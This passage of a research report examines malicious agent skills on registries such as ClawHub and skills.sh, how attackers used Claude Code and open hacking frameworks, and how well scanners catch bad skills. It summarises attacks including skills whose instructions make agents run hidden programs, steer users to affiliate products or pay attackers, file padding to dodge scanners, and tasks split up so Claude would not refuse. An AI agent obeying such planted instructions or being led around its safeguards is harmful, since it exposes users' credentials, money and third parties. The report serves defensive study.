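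| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Security company (Snyk) | 3,984 on ClawHub, up to 3 February | At least 76 (1.9%) | 534 with a critical issue (13.4%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Mainly universities | 98,380 on skills.rest and SkillsMP, January | At least 157 (0.16%) | 4,287 that matched a suspicious pattern (4.4%) |
| Earlier study cited by Liu and colleagues | Not given | 31,132 | Not determined | 26.1% with a vulnerability |

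The last column includes both malicious and insecure skills. Security companies have a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but Koi published the names of all 341 skills, so others could check them.

These rates all date from February 2026 or earlier, so they don't describe December 2026. By July, ClawHub was 24 times as large as when Koi first counted, and the 341 skills Koi flagged would have been 0.5% of the registry. When Liu's team repeated its crawl later in 2026, it found 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

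The counts also leave out MCP servers. *AgentBaiting*, by Island, another security company, describes a campaign with about 800 fake skills and MCP servers on GitHub. That figure can't be converted into a rate without the number of genuine skills and servers.

### ClawHavoc, February

ClawHavoc began within days of OpenClaw going viral. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) documents the campaign independently of Koi and lists 386 skills from seven accounts, although its tables mark three of them as not malicious. One account, hightower6eu, published 354, many of them duplicates with random letters added to the name, including 28 copies of an auto-updater.

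The malicious skills matched what early users were likely to want. Koi counted 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube, 51 for finance and social media, 34 for the betting site Polymarket and 17 for Google's office services. Another 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's command-line program. Nearly all the malicious skills used a false prerequisite that led to malware.

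On Macs, that malware was an infostealer that Koi identified as Atomic. Criminals can rent Atomic for $500 to $1,000 a month, and it steals saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a trojan that records keystrokes. Trend Micro, another security company, found the campaign on SkillsMP as well as ClawHub.

According to OpenSourceMalware, hightower6eu's skills had almost 7,000 downloads. That is only about 20 per skill, but ClawHub was so new that some of these skills ranked among its most downloaded.

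Removal was slow at first. The OpenSourceMalware team contacted ClawHub's administrators and Steinberger several times. When the team last updated its report, on 3 February, ClawHub had deleted the main account, but most of the skills were still in OpenClaw's public skills repository on GitHub. Two days later, users could still install 8 of the 76 skills that the Snyk team had confirmed as malicious. ClawHub has since removed the early skills or marked them as malicious, according to Unit 42. The server behind the campaign was still delivering malware more than three months after the first reports.

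### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

Unit 42 monitored ClawHub from February to May 2026, after the registry had started scanning skills. Its June report describes five malicious skills that were still available. Three spread malware in the established way. Two of these, published on 17 May, offered Mac users help with the trading site TradingView and sent them to an infostealer through a false prerequisite. The third, omnicogg, delivered Atomic from the same server as ClawHavoc. Its publisher had added 22 megabytes of filler to one file, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had exposed omnicogg in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

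Neither of the other two stole passwords. One, a skill called money-radar, offered financial advice to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, and it had to recommend them using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. An operator would have taken these recommendations for her own agent's advice.

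The last one, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into the publisher's own wallet to launch a new token. The publisher could buy tokens at the lowest price before the agents received any, then sell them to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. People who had never installed a skill could therefore lose money.

Unit 42 doesn't report how many people installed any of the five skills or how much they lost. OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's security product, so the reports from Koi and Unit 42 are not commercially independent of each other.

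### The Paperclip copies, July and August

The next campaign had a much higher install count. Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, describes it in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Someone using the name karli-paperclip copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 July 2026. The copies were clean until 11 July, when the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a hidden program. By then the copies already had installs and were on the site's trending list.

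The program searched more than 100 locations for developers' access keys to cloud services, code repositories, databases and other systems, and sent whatever it found to the attacker. A smaller part of the campaign imitated Browser Use, another AI tool.

The attacker also put infostealers on PyPI, the site for Python packages. Security researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The skills carried harmful instructions for three weeks, until Zenity noticed them on 1 August. Vercel, which owns skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Copies remained on users' machines, and Zenity warned that users have to delete those themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

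By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of skills. TechRadar's headline presents this as a record number of victims, but Zenity says it doesn't know how many victims there were. The total is the sum of several skills' counters, a number of which stood near 300,000. If people usually installed the skills together, the number of separate installations would be closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million. A program may also have produced many of the early installs, though Zenity doesn't claim this. One skill already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker made the copy.

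Popularity on skills.sh is not reliable evidence that a skill is safe. In February, the Snyk team scanned the site's 100 most used skills and found no critical issues, but the Paperclip copies spent much of July on its trending list.

### TrojanPony, July to November

The security company AIR Security published its findings on TrojanPony on 26 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker had been releasing "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents since July. One of the originals, ponytail, encourages an agent to write as little code as possible. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that the fakes still worked like the originals. They also installed MopsStealer, a Windows trojan that downloads more modules, including a credential stealer.

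Five of the fakes made GitHub's trending list with a total of 2,482 stars, most of which the attacker had probably bought. AIR counted 487 public repositories that contained the malware, including 413 forks of the fake skills, 50 copies of a fake PC version of Grand Theft Auto VI, and three that advertised fake AI desktop programs. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) stresses that the 487 figure counts repositories, not infected computers.

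Another 20 repositories belonged to a real developer known as Akagi201. The attacker had stolen an access token for his GitHub account and used it to add the malware to his projects, one of which had 3,300 stars. The attacker also added an automated job that sent the projects' secrets to a Telegram chat.

The original account has disappeared from GitHub, but the forks remained after it was gone. One fake was still on skills.sh on 29 November, three days after AIR's report, and had passed three security scans there.

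### Victims and losses

ClawHavoc targeted people with cryptocurrency, and the Paperclip copies and TrojanPony targeted software developers, but Koi, Unit 42 and Zenity don't report how many computers were infected or how much money was stolen. Akagi201 is a clear victim, since the attacker used his stolen token in public, but it isn't established that he lost it through a malicious skill.

Download counts don't show how many people were harmed, because a download is only the first of several steps. In ClawHavoc, the operator or her agent also had to follow the false installation instructions. On a Mac, according to Trend Micro, the user then had to type her password into a dialog box. An agent with one of the Paperclip skills had to open the setup guide, which it would normally do only if Paperclip wasn't installed yet. TrojanPony's malware runs only on Windows. People drop out at each step,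 and nobody has measured how many.

Some downloads come from programs rather than people, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts. Still, people do install skills from strangers. According to Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users*, when the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a malicious test skill on OpenClaw's registry, 16 developers in seven countries downloaded it within eight hours.

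A registry's counters can also miss victims who copy a skill directly from GitHub. People don't always choose the plugin themselves. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found and recommended repositories from the fake-plugin campaign without being given a link.

A single infection can reach people who have never used an agent. The email skill in Liu and colleagues' study would have exposed everyone who sent or received the messages it copied. TrojanPony's attacker could use one developer's token to place malware in 20 established projects, and counts of skill installs would not include people who downloaded those projects.

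## How do people use open-source agents to harm others?

In the ClawHavoc and Paperclip campaigns, plugin publishers attacked the people who installed their plugins. People can also use their own agents and plugins to attack others. Spies, extortionists and at least one lone hacktivist have done this, though mostly with commercial agents or specialised hacking software rather than OpenClaw.

An agent framework runs commands for an attacker, keeps notes so that an operation can continue for days, connects the model to ready-made tools and runs many agents at once. Commercial products such as Claude Code do this too, but an open framework also lets the attacker choose the model, including a local one that no provider can cut off.

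### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed break-ins.

The agent was Claude Code, a commercial product. The attackers built a framework around it that used MCP servers to connect the model to a browser, code analysis and standard tools for penetration testing (authorised hacking that companies pay for to find their own weaknesses). Most of these tools were open source, and the group wrote little malware of its own.

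Human operators chose the targets, approved the main steps and decided which stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours stealing and sorting a database, and a human worked on it for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based mainly on the speed and volume of requests.

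The framework clearly helped the attackers. It split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate, while the attackers claimed to be security professionals testing defences. It worked on several targets at once, and its saved notes let the attackers resume after interruptions and probably helped them hand over access to other teams. But they did not need a free choice of model, and Anthropic could ban their accounts as it found them. The attackers also had to check the agent's results, because Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

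Liu and colleagues, who confirmed the 157 malicious skills, write that GTG-1002 "leveraged a benign-looking skill to install a persistent backdoor". This is almost certainly a mistake, because Anthropic describes MCP servers and never mentions skills, and Liu and colleagues date the introduction of skills to October 2025, after Anthropic had detected the campaign. The confusion may come from an example in which Claude used stolen credentials to create a backdoor user account. The error makes a case of attackers directing their own agent look like a case of a malicious plugin, but it doesn't affect the count of 157, which came from the team's own tests.

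### Skills written for attackers

Attackers later adopted skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, including that of GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group used Claude Code skills to run its phishing and other routine work, and the human operator stepped in mainly to edit the skills. If a security product recognised the group's malware, agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer recognised it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole email from at least eight.

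A Chinese municipal cyber police unit also used Claude Code with its own skills to monitor public opinion online, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Skills made procedures easy to repeat for both groups, as they do for ordinary users. Neither group needed a public registry, because they could write the skills themselves.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the best example of attackers trying a publicly available skill. They experimented with wooyun-legacy, a skill on GitHub that draws on more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports from a Chinese website to give a model examples to follow when looking for flaws in code. Google doesn't link the skill to any break-in. Programmers could also use it to check their own software.

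### Public hacking frameworks in real attacks

Several open-source frameworks are built specifically for penetration testing. Anthropic mentions one of them, PentAGI, in its account of two operations in which attackers used publicly available frameworks of this kind.

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal actor who had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial platforms. The actor ran an open-source testing platform against a target's web applications. The platform's agents looked for weaknesses without supervision and exploited them on live systems.

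GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. These included records of party donors and members, and applications from students, some of them minors.

It's hard to tell how much of this the public frameworks made possible. Anthropic points out that the frameworks give anyone who downloads them much of what GTG-1002 had to build. But it doesn't attribute particular break-ins to PentAGI, and the hacktivist also had Claude write new tools, including the one used to break into at least four websites. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days by repeating a method that had already worked once. This shows the value of automation, but not necessarily of the open platform. The actor's stated goal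 was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

The attackers may have benefited more from being able to use any model account than from being able to choose any model. The hacktivist ran a campaign for a month on stolen access keys, and GTG-50020 stole a victim's keys and switched to them. The victims paid for the attackers' computing, and the traffic appeared to come from legitimate customers. Software that accepts any valid key makes this easy, although the hacktivist had also built a separate tool to rotate the stolen keys.

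Google Threat Intelligence Group also found a suspected China-linked attacker using two open frameworks, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike worked with a separate memory system that kept track of what the agent had found, so the agent could decide for itself which scanning tool to use next. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked that they were real. The memory and the tools both came from public software, so the framework's contribution is unusually clear. Google does not report that the attacker got into either target's systems.

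*Same AI, Different Mission*, FIR Risk's summary of Google's February findings, reports that the Chinese group APT31 invented scenarios involving HexStrike to get Google's Gemini model to write prompts for testing American targets. This evidence is weaker because it shows that the group was interested in HexStrike, but not that anyone used it in an attack.

### OpenClaw

The evidence against OpenClaw is even weaker. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experimenting with OpenClaw and a similar tool, OneClaw, on deliberately vulnerable systems. Google infers that the attackers wanted to make their code more reliable before using it, but doesn't connect the experiments to a victim.

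Virtual Uncle's *Google Just Named OpenClaw in a Hacker Threat Report* claims that hackers used OpenClaw to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google found such an exploit but doesn't link it to OpenClaw. Criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale to bypass the second login step of a popular administration tool. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped, partly because the code included an invented severity score and read like a textbook. But Google doesn't name the model or any framework, and it describes the OpenClaw experiments separately, in a passage about state-sponsored groups.

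Anthropic's list of common criminal methods includes attacks on OpenClaw. Criminals look for installations they can reach and use prompt injection to get into them.

*The Rise of OpenClaw* warns that a novice "can now purchase a 'Lateral Movement Skill'" for moving from one computer to others on the same network. This is plausible, since a skill is easy to copy and sell, but it is not evidence that a buyer has attacked anyone.

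### Fraud, spam and harassment

The largest fraud that Anthropic describes did not need an open framework. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised real people, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to continue the conversations. The studio hired real people for video calls and used other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Automation clearly made the scale possible, but Anthropic mentions only the studio's own software.

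A French advertising agency did something similar with political content. It used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news websites, and ran more than 250 fake accounts that commented on X. Most of the articles drew little response. The agency's publishing routine was fixed, so it needed a model and some ordinary code, not an agent that chose its own actions.

Harassment is more closely connected to open frameworks, because the hacktivist who used them also built a search engine for exposing people. It combined tens of millions of rows of data from stolen records and older leaks, including national health identifiers, and let visitors to hidden websites search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic treats it as a product of AI-assisted programming, so a coding agent alone might have been enough to build it. The attack on Scott Shambaugh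 involved OpenClaw, but the agent's operator denies having ordered it, so it is not a confirmed case of a person using an agent to harass someone.

### How much harm does a framework add?

Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to identify what makes some attackers more dangerous than others. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact.

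GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used only 30 attack techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues conclude that it stood out because its framework linked those techniques into one largely automatic operation. This is reasonable but partly circular, because a larger contribution from the model raises the score.

The other accounts don't show such a clear effect. Attackers who used only chat, only the programming interface or only coding agents had about the same scores. About 69% of all accounts used AI to develop malware or other capabilities, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. Most therefore seem to have used the model more to write code than to carry out attacks on its own. The comparison can't show whether frameworks matter, though, because some attackers may have connected the programming interface to their own frameworks.

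The speed of attacks is better evidence that agents add harm. Attackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A few people probably could not have done this by hand in the same time. But Anthropic notes that the attacks used familiar methods, and that humans directed every step of several of the most serious ones. Agents may therefore let attackers reach more victims without making each attack worse.

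There is therefore strong evidence that agents help small groups attack more organisations at once, but much weaker evidence that open frameworks in particular have increased the harm. No study seems to compare similar attackers with and without an open framework. The available evidence probably also misses the attacks in which openness matters most. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so its records would not include an attacker who combined a public framework with a local model.

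Local models can put a harmful system beyond a provider's reach. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. The platform was a purpose-built system rather than an open agent framework.

### The same tools in defenders' hands

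Defenders reply that they need these tools too, and that taking them away would leave more weaknesses for criminals to find. Some evidence supports this. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes Google's in-house AI systems Big Sleep, which looks for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which fixes them. Google also discovered the criminals' zero-day exploit and reported the flaw to the software's maker, which may have prevented the exploit from being used. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its GTG-1002 investigation.

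These examples show that AI can help defenders, but both companies have far more money and expertise than most organisations that criminals attack, so the examples don't show how much a small firm gains from downloading PentAGI or HexStrike. A small firm could use a free framework to test its own website, but it would need someone who can tell real findings from invented ones and fix the real ones.

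According to Anthropic, one attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Finding a flaw takes much the same skills and tools whether the person plans to report it or exploit it. Anthropic now asks security professionals to verify themselves before they use its models for some higher-risk work, but the developers of a public framework can't enforce such a check, because anyone can remove it from a copy.

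## How well do registries detect bad plugins?

ClawHub has scanned new skills automatically since February 2026 and has changed its scanners several times. The scanners are fairly good at recognising known malware but much less reliable at recognising harmful instructions. They also flag so many harmless skills that a warning alone is weak evidence that a skill is harmful.

### ClawHub's checks from January to November

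At first, ClawHub's main safeguard was requiring publishers to have a GitHub account at least a week old. This slows down people who create accounts in bulk, but an attacker can get past it by waiting a week. Download counts could also be faked. Jamieson O'Reilly inflated the count for his malicious test skill, which 16 developers downloaded within hours.

When researchers warned Steinberger about malicious skills on the registry, he reportedly replied that he had too much to do. ClawHub did let users report skills, and automatically hid any skill that more than three people had reported. Each user could have up to 20 open reports. This system can deal with a single bad listing if four people notice it, but not with hundreds. The main ClawHavoc account published 354 skills, and hiding them all at once through reports would have taken at least 71 users.

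In early February, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a Google service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* reported the partnership on 9 February, about a week after the ClawHavoc uploads. ClawHub packed each skill into an archive and computed a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the files change. If VirusTotal had already analysed an identical archive, ClawHub reused the result. Otherwise, ClawHub uploaded the archive to VirusTotal, and Google's Gemini model read the SKILL.md file and any scripts it referred to.

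ClawHub automatically approved a skill if the model judged it benign, added a warning if it seemed suspicious and blocked downloads if it seemed malicious. It repeated the scans daily. OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and conceded that a harmful instruction in plain language wouldn't match any virus signature. It also made O'Reilly its lead security adviser.

OpenClaw first searched for harmful instructions using an OpenAI Codex agent with a prompt about risks specific to agents. It later developed this into ClawScan, which considers other scanners' results alongside the skill's origin and moderation history, and gives a verdict before the skill is published. One of those scanners is Nvidia's SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions, excessive powers and differences between a skill's description and its behaviour. OpenClaw also attaches a Skill Card to each skill,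 with information that ClawHub has itself checked about the skill's publisher, origin and abilities. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) is an open-source version that lets anyone run several scanners on a skill and compare their performance on test collections.

By late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed six possible results: Pass, Review, Warn, Malicious, Pending and Error. A Pass means the audit found nothing above low risk. A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has when used as intended, so a legitimate skill that publishes posts for its user may be marked Review with medium risk.

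The audit now combines SkillSpector, Tencent's scanner A.I.G and ClawScan's own analysis. In September OpenClaw also listed VirusTotal, but only as "telemetry" that did not replace ClawScan's verdict. By late November OpenClaw had removed VirusTotal from the list, apparently without announcing the change, though VirusTotal may still run in the background.

The newer scanners also have gaps. A.I.G can't read compiled Python code, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains it until Tencent fixes the problem. Some audits also fail to finish, and OpenClaw has been testing possible causes, in one case with a skill made up of a single 8-kilobyte text file.

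People get involved mainly when something has gone wrong. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, users can report malicious or misleading listings, and a severe finding can put a publisher on hold, which may hide their existing and new skills until someone reviews the case. ClawHub can also ban accounts, and publishers can appeal. It lifts a hold if the flagged skill turns out to be harmless.

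### How much other users check

Xiong and Zhang found little sign in their June copy of ClawHub that users catch what the scanners miss. Of the 65,175 listings, 78% had neither a star nor a comment, and fewer than 2% had any comments. The researchers could still download the text of comments in March, but by June ClawHub had stopped showing it.

Xiong and Zhang also searched the skills for signs of 12 kinds of privileged action, such as running commands, reading credentials or deleting data. Of the 64,324 skills whose text they could read, 85% showed at least one sign and a quarter showed four or more. The most common signs were of running commands (58%) and using the network (57%). Fewer than 2% of the skills showed signs of destructive actions.

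These figures show how many skills mention such actions, not how many carry them out. Nearly all the matches came from patterns in the text rather than from permissions the publisher had declared. A web address could be enough to count as network access, so most useful skills would match something.

About 42,000 skills had at least one sign of privileged action but no star or comment. These skills could do real damage, and there is no visible evidence that any user has examined them. Skills without feedback weren't more powerful than the rest, and those with comments showed slightly more kinds of privileged action on average (2.9 compared with 2.3).

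A registry can't simply rely on popularity instead. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and the number of files, predicted which skills would still be listed three weeks later. None did so consistently. Across the whole registry, skills with more downloads were more likely to remain, but among skills published by March, those with more downloads were more likely to disappear. Skills can disappear for innocent reasons, so this doesn't directly test safety, but it shows how quickly a rule based on downloads can stop working.

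### Three scanners and two human reviewers

In June, ClawHub's listings showed results from three scanners: a language model, a static analysis tool that searches for dangerous patterns without running the code, and VirusTotal. All three had given usable results for 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on whether to flag 23,702 of these (38%). All three flagged only 446 skills, while 15,874 were flagged by only the language model. These flags rarely meant "malicious". The language model labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

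OpenClaw found even less overlap in its own data on 67,453 skills, where SkillSpector was one of the three scanners. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills, but only 14 of the 206 that ClawScan classified as malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. OpenClaw plausibly attributes the disagreement to the scanners looking for different things, since a skill can have broad powers without containing malware. However, ClawScan had access to VirusTotal's results when it classified the skills, so the 206 cases are not independent evidence that VirusTotal was right.

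The rates have also changed over time. In March, Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. By June the figure was about 8%. The registry had grown much larger, but such a large drop suggests that VirusTotal or ClawHub had changed what counted as suspicious.

Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners' results with human judgement to find out how often the scanners were right. To be sure of each skill's exact files, they used only skills whose current version matched an archive from 20 March, file by file. Only 276 skills qualified, 122 of which had been flagged by at least one scanner. The researchers drew a sample of 180 that covered every combination of scanner results, then weighted it to represent all 276.

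Two reviewers with seven and five years of experience labelled the 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, and was worth reviewing, even if it was not malicious. They flagged 69 skills.

| Scanner | Sensitivity: share of skills worth reviewing that it flagged | Specificity: share of other skills it did not flag | Precision: share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with |
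|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 81% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 95% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% | 51% |

Of the three scanners, the language model found the most skills worth reviewing, but it still missed 39% of them. Using all three together would still have missed some, because the reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The comparison is a little unfair to VirusTotal, which mainly looks for malware rather than every kind of concern.

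The pool is less than half a percent of the skills that all three scanners covered. None of its skills had changed since March, so newer skills may give different results. The sample is also small, so the language model's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70%.

### Why most alarms are false

The rates in the table imply that about 39% of the 276 skills in this pool were worth reviewing, which is why two thirds of the language model's flags were right. Malicious skills are much rarer, so with the same rates, a smaller share of flags would be right.

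Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, about the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed on two other registries. It uses a scanner with the language model's sensitivity of 61% and specificity of 81% (81.28% before rounding):

- Of the 160 malicious skills, the scanner flags about 98 and misses 62.
- Of the 99,840 harmless skills, it wrongly flags 18.72%, or about 18,700.

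Only about one flag in 190 would then point to a malicious skill. The static analysis tool would raise fewer false alarms, about 4,600, but catch only 35 of the 160 malicious skills.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for ClawHub, because it applies rates measured for "worth reviewing" to the narrower label "malicious". A scanner may detect blatant malware more easily than a subtle privacy problem, and some of the 18,700 skills could have real weaknesses even though their publishers meant no harm. But even a far better scanner that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless skills would produce about 1,000 false alarms, six times the number of malicious skills.

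ClawHub can't block everything that looks suspicious. In OpenClaw's data, ClawScan classified 206 skills as malicious and another 25,504 as suspicious, or 38% of the total. Users who see warnings on more than a third of the skills they look at will probably learn to ignore them.

### Repository context

Scanners raise many false alarms because they check each skill in isolation. Running commands on a server, for instance, looks dangerous unless the skill belongs to a project for managing servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether the surrounding project could explain such behaviour. They collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. Depending on the scanner and marketplace, between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills failed. Of the 27,111 skills on skills.sh that five scanners had all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five.

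The researchers then selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 model had rated high risk. They sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and a GitHub project that contained it, and could download the project in 2,887 cases. A language model compared each skill with excerpts from the project's description and code, and judged whether the project itself seemed malicious. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Without caching, each check cost about one cent, or about $1,000 per 100,000 skills.

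This is good evidence that context reduces the number of alarms, but much weaker evidence that the removed alarms were false. The researchers had no set of known malicious skills, so they couldn't measure how many the method would miss. Two people checked 20 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all 18 that were still online to be harmless, but that sample is too small to rule out a rare attack. An attacker can also write a project description that matches a malicious skill. The method also wouldn't work on ClawHub as it stands, and the study excluded ClawHub's skills from this step because they came without a GitHub project.

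ClawHub has an advantage in delivery because it hosts skill files itself, whereas skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, another marketplace, send users to GitHub. If a developer changes their GitHub account name, someone else may be able to register the old name and replace the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills exposed to this. Scanning the original files would not protect users who receive the replacement.

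### Observed execution

A registry can also run a skill and record what it does. Guo and colleagues did this to build *MalSkillBench*, a collection of 3,944 malicious skills for testing, with 4,000 harmless ones for comparison. Real attackers or others had published 703 of the malicious skills, a language model generated 3,214, and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. The harmless skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

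The researchers verified the generated skills in a sandbox that recorded network connections, file access and commands. Code attacks typically left seven matching traces. Attacks that relied on instructions left none in the system records, so a second language model had to judge them from the agent's reply. This model also passed attacks that the agent recognised and refused, so the 75.8% of instruction attacks that passed include some that failed.

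Guo and colleagues then tested existing scanners on the collection. These are five of the 12 configurations:

| Scanner | Caught, of all malicious skills | Caught, of the 703 published ones | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98% | Not stated | 23% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 93% | 98% | 37% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G) | 87% | 74% | 16% |
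| Snyk Agent Scan | 29% | 77% | 2% |
| VirusTotal | 22% | 88% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal performed very well on the published skills but poorly on the full collection. Almost 87% of the published skills delivered malware, mostly through a false prerequisite, and VirusTotal caught 99% of those. It caught only 9% of the published skills that stole credentials. A registry that tested its scanners only on past attacks could therefore be badly prepared for new kinds. VirusTotal's measured false alarm rate is probably lower than its true rate, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's own screening, which included VirusTotal at the time.

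AI-Infra-Guard, one of the scanners that ClawHub now uses, caught 99% of the code attacks but only 75% of those that relied on instructions. Sentry's scanner caught 98% of the instruction attacks but also flagged almost a quarter of ClawHub's most popular skills.

*MalSkillBench* uses execution to verify its labels, so it doesn't show how well a registry would detect bad skills by running every new one. The best evidence on that is from Liu and colleagues, who ran 4,287 suspicious candidates in containers and narrowed them to 762, of which reviewers confirmed 157. About one alarm in five was real, far better than one in 190, although the candidates had already gone through a first filter. Running skills works best against code that acts immediately. It can miss code that waits for a particular date or user request, and attacks that exist only as instructions.

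Attackers also adapt to the checks, and Unit 42 still found malicious skills on ClawHub months after scanning began.

### Small audit models

Many of the better scanners send a skill's files to a large commercial model, which a company may not want for its private skills. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model small enough to run locally could scan skills instead. Small models did badly when they were simply given the whole skill, because they missed evidence spread across several files.

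SkillLite therefore divides the work between ordinary programs and the small model, by default a version of Google's Gemma 4. Programs first search every file for sensitive actions and hidden content. The model then reads SKILL.md and works out what the skill should need to do. Another program combines the evidence with the surrounding code, and the model decides whether the skill's stated purpose justifies what the programs found. When the researchers removed the step that works out the purpose, the share of malicious skills caught in one test collection fell from 96% to 29%.

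The main results are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and precision into one number between 0 and 1. SkillLite scored 0.905 on *MalSkillBench*, 0.966 on SkillTrustBench, and 0.807 on a third collection, which combines Liu and colleagues' 157 confirmed malicious skills with 299 harmless ones. It took 19 to 29 seconds per skill. AI-Infra-Guard scored a similar 0.797 on the third collection but took 94 seconds.

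The third score is the most relevant to registries because it was measured on malicious skills from real marketplaces. SkillLite missed 26% of them and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. In the example with 100,000 skills, it would catch 118 malicious skills, miss 42 and raise about 4,800 false alarms. One flag in 42 would be right, instead of one in 190. AI-Infra-Guard missed only 13% but raised more than three times as many false alarms, so the better choice depends on what happens to flagged skills.

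Ou and colleagues ran most of the competing scanners with the same small model, and some might do better with a larger one. Their comparison also left out Sentry's scanner, which was the strongest in Guo and colleagues' test. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Wenbo Guo worked on both *MalSkillBench* and SkillLite.

### Signed publishers and human review

A digital signature, unlike a scan, shows that a release came from the holder of a particular key. A registry can link that key to a verified person or company, which would make impersonation harder. ClawHub already names an owner for 99.8% of its listings, but an account name is not a verified identity. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that people can abuse this by registering a publisher name that users would associate with someone else. When such names are disputed,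 OpenClaw staff review evidence of who should own them.

Identity checks would also make bans more effective. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, so a ban would seriously set back an attacker who couldn't easily open another account. Limiting how many skills a new publisher can release might achieve some of this more easily, without asking anyone for identification.

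Verification would burden honest amateurs most. Someone who wants to share a single text file may not bother if she has to prove her identity first, and ClawHub grew quickly partly because publishing was easy. Signatures also don't show that a skill is safe. A verified publisher can still write a harmful one, and an attacker who gets into a developer's account, as TrojanPony's did with Akagi201's, may be able to sign releases too.

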